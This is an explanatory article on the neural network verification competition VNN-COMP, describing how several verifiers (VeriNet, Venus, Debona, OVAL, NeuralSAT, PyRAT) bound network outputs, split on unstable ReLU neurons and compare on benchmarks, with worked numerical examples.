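# VeriNet, Venus, Debona, OVAL, NeuralSAT and PyRAT: challengers in the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP

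## The problem the tools solve and the method most of them share

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest, held since 2020, between programs that check the behaviour of neural networks by mathematical proof. Each program, or verifier, receives a trained network and a property it should have, and must either prove that the property holds for every input in a given set or produce an input that breaks it. α,β-CROWN, from a group of mostly American universities, has led recent rankings. Six of its challengers are VeriNet and Venus from Imperial College London, Debona from RWTH Aachen University, OVAL from the University of Oxford, NeuralSAT from George Mason University, and PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List.

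An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Since 2024, the "regular" track has consisted of the benchmarks that at least half of the teams vote for (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances, with networks that classify images, predict power flows in a grid or steer aircraft (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool has only 20 seconds for an instance about classifying a sentence and 116 seconds for one about avoiding a mid-air collision.

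### Properties and counterexamples

A property has two parts, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, write it as the implication that if x belongs to the input set, the network's output N(x) meets the condition. A counterexample is an allowed input for which the condition fails.

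The usual case is the robustness of an image classifier, which computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. The classifier is robust at a correctly labelled picture if the correct label keeps the highest score however an adversary changes the pixel values, as long as each changes by at most a small amount ε. The input set is a box, with one interval of width 2ε for each pixel value.

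Testing cannot prove that such a property holds, because there are too many pictures to try. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, consists of 3,072 numbers. With ε = 2/255, a common choice, each number can take up to five whole-number levels, so there are up to 5^3072 possible pictures, a figure with more than 2,000 digits. Attack programs search the box more efficiently, typically by following the network's gradient towards a wrong label. A successful attack disproves the property, which anyone can confirm by running the network on the altered picture. If the attack fails, the property may still be false, as Brix and colleagues point out.

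Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, bring all such problems into one form. They add a final layer that turns the condition into a single number, positive exactly when the condition holds. For a classifier with one rival label, that number is the correct label's score minus the rival's; with several rivals it is the smallest of these differences. Verification then comes down to the sign of a minimum. If the smallest value over the whole input set is positive, the property holds, and the value is the margin by which it holds. Otherwise the input that attains the minimum is a counterexample. (The competition's file format describes the counterexample instead of the property, so "unsat" in its results means proved and "sat" means broken.)

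### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is complete if it always reaches a yes or a no, given enough time. Some entrants in the competition lack one of these qualities. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen entered in 2026, is sound but incomplete. It runs an attack, computes bounds on the output, and answers "unknown" if the bounds do not suffice. SobolBox, from IIT Gandhinagar in India, samples the network at many points and reports a proof when the range of sampled outputs contains no violation. Its developer describes those verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, because the true range may be wider than the sampled one.

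PyRAT's developers claim that, for ReLU networks, the tool's bounds always enclose the true outputs and it reaches a definite answer given enough time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces their description.

Such claims usually concern exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so a bound that is correct on paper can be slightly too tight when computed. Brix and colleagues judged that few or none of the tools submitted up to 2022 were sound when rounding is taken into account. PyRAT's team claims soundness under rounding, but only for runs on an ordinary processor (CPU), without a graphics processor (GPU).

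### Why unstable neurons make the problem hard

Most networks in the competition alternate linear layers, which multiply by weights and add constants, with the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is active when its input z is positive, and then passes z on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. If each neuron stayed either active or inactive across the whole input set, the network would be a single linear function there. Finding the minimum would then be a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly.

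The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, whose computed input range contains both negative and positive values. Each may be active for some allowed inputs and inactive for others, so n unstable neurons allow up to 2^n combinations of states, which is more than a billion when n is 30. One image classifier in the 2021 competition had 14,436 ReLUs (Bak, Liu and Johnson, *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, 2021), though not all of them are necessarily unstable for a given picture. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a solver that simply works through the cases may need a number of linear-programming calls exponential in the number of ReLUs.

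Better programming helps, but the problem is NP-hard, a result that Bunel and colleagues credit to 2017 work by Guy Katz and colleagues. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built a benchmark from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. Manino encoded each formula as a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that could quickly handle all such networks would therefore be a fast 3-SAT solver.

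Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, by Linhan Li and NeuralSAT's co-developer ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the outputs stay the same, which makes the same property harder to prove. Even networks trained for provable robustness can be hard to verify. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. It ran out of time on 2,994 properties, about 5%, and on 14% for the worst of the six networks.

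### A worked example

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how verifiers cope. Let

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 0.5), y = a − b,

with x anywhere between −1 and 1. The property to prove is y ≤ 0.6.

This is easy to check by hand. The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 0.5, so the property holds with a margin of 0.1. But nobody can graph a network with 3,072 inputs, so a verifier has to work from bounds.

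The method that takes the least computation, **plain intervals**, tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity separately. Since x lies in [−1, 1], a lies in [0, 1]. Since x − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5], b lies in [0, 0.5]. The upper bound on y is the largest a minus the smallest b, or 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is far too loose because it combines a = 1 with b = 0, although a reaches 1 only at x = 1, where b is 0.5.

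**The linear relaxation.** A relaxation keeps the connection to x by enclosing each neuron's bent graph between straight lines. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its output is then never below 0 and never below z, and it is never above the line that joins the two ends of the graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The three lines form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. For neuron a, with l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (x + 1)/2. Neuron b enters y with a minus sign, so its lower lines matter: b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5. Together they give

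y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x − 0.5).

The right-hand side rises until x = 0.5 and falls afterwards. Its peak is 0.75, so y ≤ 0.75. (Both lower lines are necessary here. With b ≥ 0 alone the bound is 1 again, and with b ≥ x − 0.5 alone it is 1.5.)

The relaxation has removed half of the error, but the bound of 0.75 is still above 0.6. The bound peaks at x = 0.5, where the real output is only 0.5. The bound alone is not enough to determine whether the property is false or the triangle is too loose.

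**Splitting.** Both neurons are unstable. Consider the two states of neuron a separately, which here means splitting on the sign of x.

If x ≥ 0, neuron a is active, so a equals x exactly. The triangle for a is no longer needed, and the bound becomes y ≤ x − max(0, x − 0.5), which never exceeds 0.5.

If x ≤ 0, neuron a is inactive and a = 0. The input of b then lies in [−1.5, −0.5], so b is also inactive and y = 0.

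Both cases stay below 0.6 and together cover every allowed input, which proves the property. Neuron b was still unstable in the case x ≥ 0, but splitting it was unnecessary.

### The branch-and-bound loop

For larger networks a verifier repeats these steps many times over. The procedure goes by the name of branch and bound, and Bunel and colleagues set it out in general form. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, which at the start contains only the original problem, and proceeds as follows:

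1. Take a subproblem from the list and search it for a counterexample. If one turns up, stop: the property is false.
2. Compute a bound on the output over the subproblem.
3. If the bound proves the property there, discard the subproblem. Once the list is empty, the property holds everywhere.
4. Otherwise split the subproblem into smaller ones, put these on the list, and go back to step 1.

To split on a neuron, as *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes, a verifier makes two copies of the subproblem and requires the neuron's input to be non-negative in one and negative in the other. After enough splits, no unstable neurons remain, so each subproblem is linear and a linear program gives its exact minimum. The loop is therefore complete for ReLU networks, as long as every bound is sound and the verifier solves the final linear programs exactly. Brix and colleagues note that its running time grows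 exponentially with the depth of splitting that a proof requires.

Tools differ mainly in how they compute bounds and how they split problems. A split can either fix the state of a neuron or cut the range of an input. These lead to very different searches in a real network, although they are equivalent in the worked example because the input of neuron a is x itself. The order in which tools process subproblems matters mostly when a counterexample exists, since a proof has to resolve every subproblem anyway.

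The two choices also affect each other. Suppose a verifier used only plain intervals on the example and split by halving the range of x. On the piece from 0 to 1 it would again find y ≤ 1 and have to keep splitting. The proof would end with ten pieces, eight of them of width 1/16 between x = 0.5 and x = 1, whereas the relaxation needed only two. But a tighter bound takes longer to compute, and Bunel and colleagues found that refining every intermediate bound after every split is not always worth the time.

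By the competition's second year, branch and bound had become the standard design of successful entrants. Brix and colleagues report that the top two tools of 2021 and the top three of 2022 all used it, and Ladner and colleagues describe the best tools in 2026 the same way, with the bounds now computed on GPUs. SuperSimple, which does not use branch and bound, gives some idea of what the method contributes. On the 2026 regular track it found 1,007 counterexamples, against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs, against 1,982. SuperSimple took part in 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN in 24, so branch and bound does not account for the whole gap. Still, a plain attack finds most of the known counterexamples, and the more elaborate tools gain their advantage mainly from proofs.

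### The six tools

VeriNet, Venus, Debona and OVAL date from the competition's early years. SAIL (2020), the Imperial College group behind VeriNet and Venus, entered both in the first edition, which had no ranking. Debona began as a modified copy of VeriNet. NeuralSAT and PyRAT first appear among the entrants listed in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023), and the 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports list both again. NeuralSAT's design comes from solvers for logic problems, but it too splits on neuron states and discards cases by bounding. Bunel and colleagues had already shown that Reluplex and Planet, two older verifiers based on such solvers, are special cases of this loop of splitting and bounding.

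| Tool | Team | Institution | Core idea | Years entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | Patrick Henriksen, Alessio Lomuscio | Imperial College London | Bounds written as linear functions of the input, refined by splitting neurons | 2020–2022 |
| Venus | Panagiotis Kouvaros, Alessio Lomuscio | Imperial College London | Mixed-integer linear programming (some variables must be whole numbers), with dependencies between neurons used to shrink the search | 2020–2021 |
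| OVAL | Alessandro De Palma, Florian Jaeckle, M. Pawan Kumar | University of Oxford | Branch and bound on many subproblems at once on a GPU | 2020–2021 |
| Debona | Christopher Brix, Thomas Noll | RWTH Aachen University | VeriNet's approach with independent upper and lower bounds | 2021–2022 |
| NeuralSAT | Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen | George Mason University | Learning from failed combinations of neuron states, as logic solvers do | 2023–2026 |
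| PyRAT | Augustin Lemesle and colleagues | CEA-List | Zonotopes (sets made of a centre point plus shared noise terms), with splits on inputs or neurons | 2023–2026 |

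## How VeriNet, Debona and PyRAT bound a network's output

The triangle in the worked example has two lower lines. This is not a problem with two neurons, but each later neuron combines the lines of the neurons before it, so the number of constraints can grow very quickly as the analysis goes deeper. DeepPoly, a verifier from ETH Zurich presented in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), therefore keeps only one lower line per neuron. VeriNet, Debona and the simplest mode of PyRAT do the same, but they differ in which lower line they keep and in what they do when the resulting bound is too loose.

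### VeriNet: one equation and a row of errors

VeriNet uses symbolic interval propagation, which carries formulas in the network's inputs from layer to layer, whereas plain interval propagation carries only numeric bounds. Brix and Noll (2020) illustrate the benefit in *Debona*. If a lies between 0 and 1, plain intervals bound a − 0.5a between −0.5 and 1. Symbolic propagation simplifies the expression to 0.5a, which gives the tighter bounds 0 and 0.5.

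An unstable ReLU neuron interrupts this, since no single linear formula describes its output. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, solved the problem in Neurify, a verifier from Columbia University, by enclosing the neuron between two parallel lines. If its input z ranges from l to u, then

u·z/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line is the one from the triangle. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. Wang and colleagues proved that this choice minimizes the largest possible error.

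Parallel lines make the bookkeeping light. In VeriNet, as Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, describe it, every neuron has a single equation, computed as if all earlier ReLUs sat on their lower lines. Beside it stands a row of errors, one for each earlier unstable neuron, which record how far the equation would shift if that neuron sat on its upper line. VeriNet works through the network like this:

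1. At the input, each equation is just the input itself, and there are no errors.
2. At a linear layer, multiply the equations and the errors by the weights, and add the layer's constants to the equations.
3. To get the lowest input of a neuron, take the minimum of its equation over the input box and add its negative errors. For the highest, take the maximum and add the positive errors.
4. At a ReLU, leave active neurons as they are and set inactive ones to zero. For an unstable neuron, multiply its equation and errors by u/(u − l), and add a new error of −lu/(u − l), the vertical distance between the two lines.

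In the worked example, neuron a gets the equation x/2 with an error of 0.5, and neuron b gets (x − 0.5)/4 with an error of 0.375. The output y = a − b then has the equation x/4 + 0.125, with errors of +0.5 and −0.375. Its upper bound is x/4 + 0.625, which reaches 0.875 at x = 1. This is tighter than the bound of 1 from plain intervals but looser than the 0.75 from the triangle.

VeriNet next builds a linear program whose only variables are the network's inputs, whereas MILP-based verifiers must also encode the hidden neurons. For each wrong label, the solver looks for an allowed input at which the upper bound on the wrong label's score minus the correct label's score is zero or more. VeriNet subtracts the two scores before it adds up the errors, so that errors common to both cancel. If the solver finds no such input for any label, the network is robust. Before the first split, the allowed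 inputs form a box, and the bound's maximum can be computed directly from its equation. The solver is needed only after the first split, when further linear constraints apply.

An input that the solver finds may be a false alarm. When testing y ≤ 0.6 in the example, the solver might return x = 1, where the bound is 0.875 but the real output is 0.5. VeriNet checks by running the network on the input, and if the alarm is false, it starts an attack from that input. The attack follows the gradient to lower the correct label's score relative to the wrong one, and clips the input back into the box after every step. It ends when it reaches a real counterexample, stops making progress or uses up its steps.

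If the attack fails, VeriNet splits a neuron. The 2020 version picks the neuron whose errors widen the output bounds most. In *DEEPSPLIT*, Henriksen and Lomuscio later added the neuron's indirect effects through other neurons. In the example, VeriNet picks a. But in the case x ≥ 0, the band around b still leaves an upper bound of at least 0.75, so VeriNet must also split b. The proof therefore needs three pieces, whereas it needs two with the triangle.

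The same method handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which has an S-shaped curve. VeriNet uses the chord between the two ends of the curve as the upper line if the chord stays above the curve. Otherwise it tries the tangent at the middle of the input range, and if that also cuts the curve, it moves the point of contact until the tangent just clears the lower end. Henriksen and Lomuscio proved that these lines enclose the least area. VeriNet is sound for networks with these activation functions but complete only for ReLU networks.

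Their main experiment compared VeriNet with Neurify on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It used three fully connected networks with 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLUs, pixel changes of up to 1, 2, 5, 10 or 15 levels out of 255, and a one-hour limit per case. Of 1,350 cases, 810 were robust and 453 had a counterexample. Both tools ran out of time on 81, and the comparison omits six in which Neurify failed to stop at the limit. VeriNet found every counterexample in less than a second, while Neurify timed out on several. If each timeout counts as an hour, VeriNet was 4,068 times faster in total on the cases with counterexamples. It was roughly ten times faster on proofs that required splitting.

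The newest Neurify at the time already computed bounds in the same way, so neither gain comes from better bounds. VeriNet split a neuron in only one of the 453 cases with a counterexample, so the attack accounts for nearly all of the speed-up on those cases. Henriksen and Lomuscio attribute the faster proofs to how VeriNet chooses which neuron to split. The margin was smaller on a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, where VeriNet proved 42 of 50 images robust to changes of up to 5 levels and Neurify proved 37.

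They also ran VeriNet on a CIFAR-10 network with 56,384 ReLUs, to their knowledge the largest that any complete method had verified. It proved the network robust on 43 of 50 images for ε = 0.1 and on none for ε = 0.5. Pixels in an 8-bit image take whole-number values from 0 to 255, so for any ε below 1 the original is the only such image in the box. The result shows that the method can run on a network this large, but it is little evidence of robustness to changes that an image file could contain.

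### Debona: bounds that need not be parallel

Take a neuron whose input z ranges from −3 to 1. The parallel lines are z/4 and (z + 3)/4. At z = −3 the lower line falls to −0.75, although a ReLU never outputs less than 0. Debona can use 0 itself as the lower bound. The upper line stays where it was, and the enclosed area shrinks from 3 to 2. (The full triangle, with both lower lines, has an area of 1.5.)

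The rule is to use 0 if l + u is negative and z otherwise. For this neuron, the line z would have enclosed an area of 6. The better line never encloses more area than the parallel band, and the areas are equal only when the range is symmetric about zero. DeepPoly used the same rule earlier. It compares the areas, u(u − l)/2 for the line 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for the line z, and chooses the line with the smaller one. Bak and colleagues reproduce a description in which Debona's developers acknowledge that the idea had already been published independently.

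Separate bounds make each pass through the network take more computation. Suppose a later neuron adds up several terms that all depend on one earlier neuron. With parallel lines, those terms share an equation and cancel as the calculation moves forward. Because Debona uses separate lines, it has to trace every path back to the input and collect the terms before it can choose which line to insert. For a network with n layers, the number of steps grows with n² instead of n.

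Brix and Noll first tested the change in a partial rewrite of Neurify, but the version they entered in the competition is a fork of VeriNet. They compared Neurify, the rewrite alone and the rewrite with separate bounds on 1,000 MNIST images per network. On six fully connected networks, the rewrite's average running time was 18 to 87% lower with separate bounds than without them. Separate bounds and the more efficient code together reduced the average running time by 53 to 94% compared with Neurify. The 94% comes from the network with two layers of 512 neurons, and the average includes only images that all three programs could finish. Debona left 717 of that network's 1,000 images undecided, and Neurify left 736.

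The bounds improved most clearly on a convolutional network, where the average width of the initial output range fell from 21.5 to 14.6 and the number of proofs rose from 674 to 865. But on the network with 512 neurons per layer, the number of counterexamples found fell from 252 to 224. Brix and Noll attribute this drop to a changed search order that pushed some counterexamples past the time limit.

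A smaller area around each neuron also doesn't always give a tighter bound on the output. In the worked example, the input of b ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so Debona's rule replaces b's lower line with 0. The upper bound on y becomes (x + 1)/2, which reaches 1, compared with 0.875 for the parallel lines. The bound is looser because Debona's rule is less accurate where b is active, which in this example is where the bound on y peaks.

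### PyRAT: zonotopes

PyRAT, in development at CEA since 2019, pushes a whole set of inputs through the network and checks where it lands. The set is usually a zonotope. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, define it by writing each coordinate as

x_i = c_i + g_i1·e_1 + … + g_im·e_m,

where the noise terms e_1 to e_m each take any value between −1 and 1. The numbers c_i form the centre. All coordinates share the same noise terms, which is how the zonotope keeps track of the relations between them. The range of x_i is c_i plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

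A linear layer with weights W and constants k turns the centre c into Wc + k and the coefficient matrix G into WG, with no loss of precision. For an unstable ReLU, PyRAT adopts the step from DeepZ, a verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. It multiplies the zonotope by u/(u − l), and adds half the distance between the parallel lines as a constant and the other half as a new noise term. For the neuron with range [−3, 1] this gives

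z/4 + 3/8 + (3/8)·e_new.

At e_new = −1 the expression equals z/4, and at e_new = 1 it equals (z + 3)/4, which are the edges of VeriNet's band. In the worked example, this step gives y = 0.1875 + 0.25e_1 + 0.25e_2 − 0.1875e_3, whose maximum is again 0.875. Until the first split, VeriNet's equations and errors are a zonotope written in different notation.

Shared noise terms also help when comparing outputs. Lemesle and colleagues give the example y_0 = 3e_0 + 2e_1 − 2 and y_1 = e_0 + 2e_1. Here y_0 ranges from −7 to 3 and y_1 from −3 to 3, and the ranges alone are not enough to determine whether y_0 ≤ y_1. But the difference y_0 − y_1 is 2e_0 − 2, which is never positive, so y_0 ≤ y_1. PyRAT computes such differences in a final layer that it adds to the network.

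Each unstable neuron adds a noise term and slows later layers, so PyRAT can merge some of them at a cost in precision. It also computes plain intervals alongside every zonotope and intersects the two, which removes impossible values such as −0.75 after a ReLU. When this is still too loose, PyRAT has two richer kinds of zonotope:

- Constrained zonotopes add linear conditions on the noise terms. For every unstable neuron, PyRAT adds the triangle's two lower lines as conditions. Finding a range is then an optimisation problem, and PyRAT improves the bound by gradient ascent on a reformulated version, the Lagrangian dual. Every intermediate value there is already a valid bound, so it can stop at any time.
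- Hybrid zonotopes include noise terms that can only be −1 or 1. They represent a ReLU network exactly, but reading off the output range requires solving a MILP.

Splitting can tighten any of these bounds. For networks with few inputs, PyRAT cuts the range of one input into equal parts, choosing the input with a heuristic called ReCIPH. ReCIPH scores each input by summing the coefficients that link it to the outputs and multiplying the sum by the width of the input's range. According to *CAISAR* (2022), a paper on a platform that includes PyRAT, this estimate of influence replaces the simpler rule of cutting the widest interval first. For networks with many inputs, PyRAT splits ReLU neurons instead. It ranks them by the coefficient of each neuron's noise term in the output, weighted by how large a change fixing the neuron's state would make. Lemesle and colleagues concede that this ranking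 ignores the effect on later neurons.

They compared the options on three problems. The first is a network with 75 neurons and 7 inputs that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms. The second is ACAS-Xu, a family of collision-avoidance networks with 5 inputs. The third is a CIFAR-100 image classifier with 3,072 inputs. The table gives the number of properties proved and the total time.

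| Method | Mooring lines (4 properties) | ACAS-Xu (186) | CIFAR-100 (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes, no splitting | 0 in 0.1 s | 4 in 27 s | 0 in 100 s |
| Constrained zonotopes, no splitting | 0 in 0.2 s | 42 in 137 s | 8 in 262 s |
| Zonotopes, input splitting | 4 in 95 s | 133 in 3,377 s | not reported |
| Constrained zonotopes, input splitting | 4 in 140 s | 138 in 2,921 s | 8 in 8,216 s |
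| Constrained zonotopes, ReLU splitting | 4 in 95 s | 83 in 11,022 s | 32 in 6,277 s |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 4 in 6 s | 22 in 18,184 s | timed out on all |

No method is best for every network. One pass over the mooring network takes about 0.006 seconds with plain zonotopes and 0.03 with constrained ones, so constrained zonotopes save time only if their extra precision cuts the number of passes by more than about 80%. On the hardest mooring property, they cut it from 10,113 to 2,967, which was not enough, but on ACAS-Xu they did save time. Exact hybrid zonotopes are by far the fastest with 75 neurons but nearly useless with more. Input splitting works well with 5 inputs but adds no proofs with 3,072, where ReLU splitting quadruples the number of proofs.

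To stay sound under rounding, PyRAT rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up at every operation. This guarantee covers only CPU runs, because PyRAT cannot control the rounding mode on a GPU. Kaulen and colleagues list PyRAT on a machine without a GPU in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues list it on one with a GPU in 2026. Any proofs it computed on that GPU lack the guarantee.

In 2026 PyRAT also gained support for properties that involve several inputs or several networks, which the competition's new file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express. For example, a property might require that two networks give nearly the same output for the same input. Bounding each network separately would lose the connection between them. But if both start from the same zonotope, their outputs share noise terms, and subtracting one output from the other cancels what they have in common, as in the example with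 y_0 and y_1.

### CORA, nnenum and NNV

CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, also relies on zonotopes. It processes many of them at once on a GPU and compensates for their looseness by splitting inputs and neurons together and by repeatedly narrowing the region that could contain unsafe inputs. nnenum, from Stony Brook University, and NNV, from Vanderbilt University, use star sets, which resemble PyRAT's constrained zonotopes. A star set's coefficients have to satisfy linear conditions, so it can represent the full triangle, or the exact output once the tool has split every unstable neuron. However, each bound requires solving a linear program, where a zonotope needs only simple addition, and in exact mode the number of sets can double with every unstable neuron. Both tools therefore try less demanding methods first. nnenum combines three types of zonotope with star sets, while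 NNV starts with a loose approximation, tightens it with the help of zonotopes and computes the exact set only as a last resort. The exact set lets NNV identify all the inputs that violate the property, rather than a single counterexample. For networks too large for these methods, NNV has a statistical method that runs on a GPU, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

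## How OVAL, VeriNet, Venus and NeuralSAT split the problem

When bounds alone do not settle an instance, the verifier has to split it on an unstable neuron, and a network may have thousands of them. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, measured how much the choice of neuron matters on an image classifier with 6,756 ReLUs. With the bounding method fixed, switching to the selection rule used in OVAL cut the average number of subproblems from about 15,400 to 1,700. VeriNet and Venus have their own rules, while NeuralSAT uses OVAL's and also records the combinations of neuron states that have already failed.

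### OVAL: a shortlist of neurons

OVAL has separate components for branching, bounding and falsification, which is the search for counterexamples. The surest way to branch would be to try every possible split and compute proper bounds for both halves, but this takes far too long. OVAL's rule, Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), tries only a few:

1. Score every unstable neuron in one backward pass through the network. The score estimates how much a split would improve the output bound in the half that gains less. A backup score multiplies the greatest height of the triangle's upper line above the ReLU by that line's weight in the current bound.
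2. In each layer, keep the neuron with the best score and the one with the best backup score.
3. Compute quick bounds for both halves of each split on this shortlist. OVAL takes the better of two one-pass methods: CROWN, on which α,β-CROWN builds, and a method by Wong and Kolter that uses the same parallel lines as VeriNet.
4. Split on the neuron whose worse half has the better bound.

For a network with six layers of 50 ReLUs, the shortlist has at most 12 neurons, so step 3 computes at most 24 quick bounds instead of up to 600.

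FSB scores each split by its worse half because a proof has to cover both halves. The rule it replaced favoured neurons that helped a lot in one half. When De Palma and colleagues changed only this part of the score, the average time fell from 524 to 300 seconds on a network with 6,244 ReLUs, but rose from 234 to 256 seconds on a deeper one with 6,756. Adding the shortlist and the quick bounds cut the average time on the deeper network to 32 seconds. FSB was also faster on all three test networks than a neural network trained to choose the splits, which took 88 seconds on the deeper one.

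**Bounding.** OVAL works with the triangle relaxation but does without a general linear-programming solver. It gives neighbouring layers separate copies of the values they share. The copies ought to agree, and OVAL replaces this requirement with a penalty:

q(ρ) = min [ output + Σ ρ_k · (second copy_k − first copy_k) ].

Once the weights ρ are fixed, OVAL can solve a small problem for each layer separately. For an unstable neuron, it only has to compare the three corners of the triangle. As with PyRAT's constrained zonotopes, every intermediate result is a valid bound, so OVAL can improve ρ step by step and stop at any time.

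More steps give a tighter bound but leave less time for splitting. OVAL starts with few steps and keeps a running average of how much each split improves the bound. It moves to a slower setting when the extra tightness, divided by how many times longer that setting takes, exceeds the average. For example, if a setting takes twice as long and tightens the bound by 0.1 on a test subproblem, OVAL switches once splits improve the bound by less than 0.05 on average. Bak and colleagues report that in the 2021 competition OVAL chose between β-CROWN, which solves the triangle relaxation, and Active Set, which uses a tighter relaxation for harder properties.

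**Parallel subproblems.** Computing bounds uses the same matrix operations as running the network, so a GPU can do it efficiently. OVAL takes the 100 to 1,600 subproblems with the lowest bounds, splits them all and bounds the resulting halves together.

De Palma and colleagues tested these ideas on three CIFAR-10 networks with 100 robustness properties each. Lu and Kumar introduced this test set in 2020, choosing each ε so that the property was neither too easy nor too hard to verify. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. The table shows the average time, counting each timeout as one hour, and the share of properties that timed out.

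| Version | 3,172 ReLUs | 6,244 ReLUs | 6,756 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial solver (Gurobi), older branching rule | 1,352 s, 25% | 1,237 s, 17% | 783 s, 7% |
| Bounding on a GPU | 809 s, 20% | 499 s, 10% | 207 s, 3% |
| FSB | 527 s, 11% | 246 s, 6% | 31 s, 0% |
| Tighter neuron ranges, computed only once | 329 s, 7% | 230 s, 6% | 11.4 s, 0% |
| Adaptive number of bounding steps | 309 s, 7% | 166 s, 4% | 10.5 s, 0% |

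The GPU version has looser bounds than Gurobi but makes up for it by processing more subproblems. On the smallest network it processed an average of 166,000 subproblems, against 7,000 for Gurobi, and still finished sooner. This doesn't work if the bounds are too loose. With only the one-pass methods as bounds, 66% of the properties timed out.

OVAL also gives up precision for speed in the fourth row, where it no longer updates the neurons' ranges after a split. In the worked example, y = a − b, with a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.5). When b is inactive, x is at most 0.5. If the verifier updates the range of a's input to [−1, 0.5], the bound on y drops to 0.5, which proves the property y ≤ 0.6. With the old range of [−1, 1], the bound stays at 0.75.

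On two larger networks, with 16,643 and 49,411 ReLUs, OVAL timed out on 5% and 14% of the properties, and the 2020 version of VeriNet timed out on 23% and 34%. The comparison favors OVAL, which had a GPU and an hour per property, while VeriNet had an eight-core processor and five minutes.

### VeriNet: effects on later neurons

The 2020 version of VeriNet splits the neuron whose own errors widen the output bounds most. A small network shows how this can go wrong. As before, let a = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, but now let c = ReLU(a + 0.3) and y = c − a. Since a is never negative, c is always active and y is always 0.3.

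VeriNet's parallel lines, however, allow a to fall to −0.5. The input of c then appears to range from −0.2 to 1.3, so c counts as unstable and gets an error of its own. That error adds 0.173 to the width of the output bounds, while the error of a adds only 0.067 because a enters y twice with opposite signs. By this measure, c is the neuron to split. But the case where c is inactive can never occur, and the bounds are too loose to rule it out. The upper bound on y in that case is still 0.5, the same as before the split.

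Splitting a is much better. Either a = x with x ≥ 0, or a = 0. In both cases the input of c is at least 0.3, so c becomes stable, its error vanishes as well, and the bound is exact. VeriNet's later rule, DeepSplit, accounts for such indirect effects by rating a neuron partly on how splitting it would change the relaxations of the neurons after it. By the 2021 competition, VeriNet included this rule and a more compact linear program.

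### Venus: neurons that fix each other's state

Venus turns the whole instance into a MILP. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, set out the standard encoding, which they credit to Tjeng and colleagues. Take a neuron with input z between l and u and output r, and let s be its state, 1 for active and 0 for inactive. Then

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·s, r ≤ z − l(1 − s), with s either 0 or 1.

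If s = 0, the conditions force r = 0 and z ≤ 0. If s = 1, they force r = z and z ≥ 0. A solver usually starts by letting s take any value between 0 and 1, which gives exactly the triangle, and then branches on the states.

Many combinations of neuron states cannot occur. Venus looks for dependencies, where the state of one neuron determines the state of another. In the worked example, the input of b is always 0.5 less than the input of a, so b must be inactive whenever a is inactive. That leaves three of the four combinations. For two neurons in the same layer, a verifier can find this dependency by computing the largest input of b over the region where a is inactive. If that value is negative, b is inactive throughout the region.

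A MILP solver can use the dependency as a cut, an extra inequality that removes impossible combinations without removing any possible one. Here the cut is s_b ≤ s_a, which excludes only "a inactive, b active". It doesn't tighten the relaxation in this example, because the values that give the bound of 0.75, s_a = 0.75 and s_b = 0, already satisfy it. The cut helps during the search, when setting s_a to 0 forces s_b to 0 as well. Venus's later branching rule builds on this by preferring neurons whose state fixes the states of many others, so that the solver receives subproblems with fewer whole-number variables.

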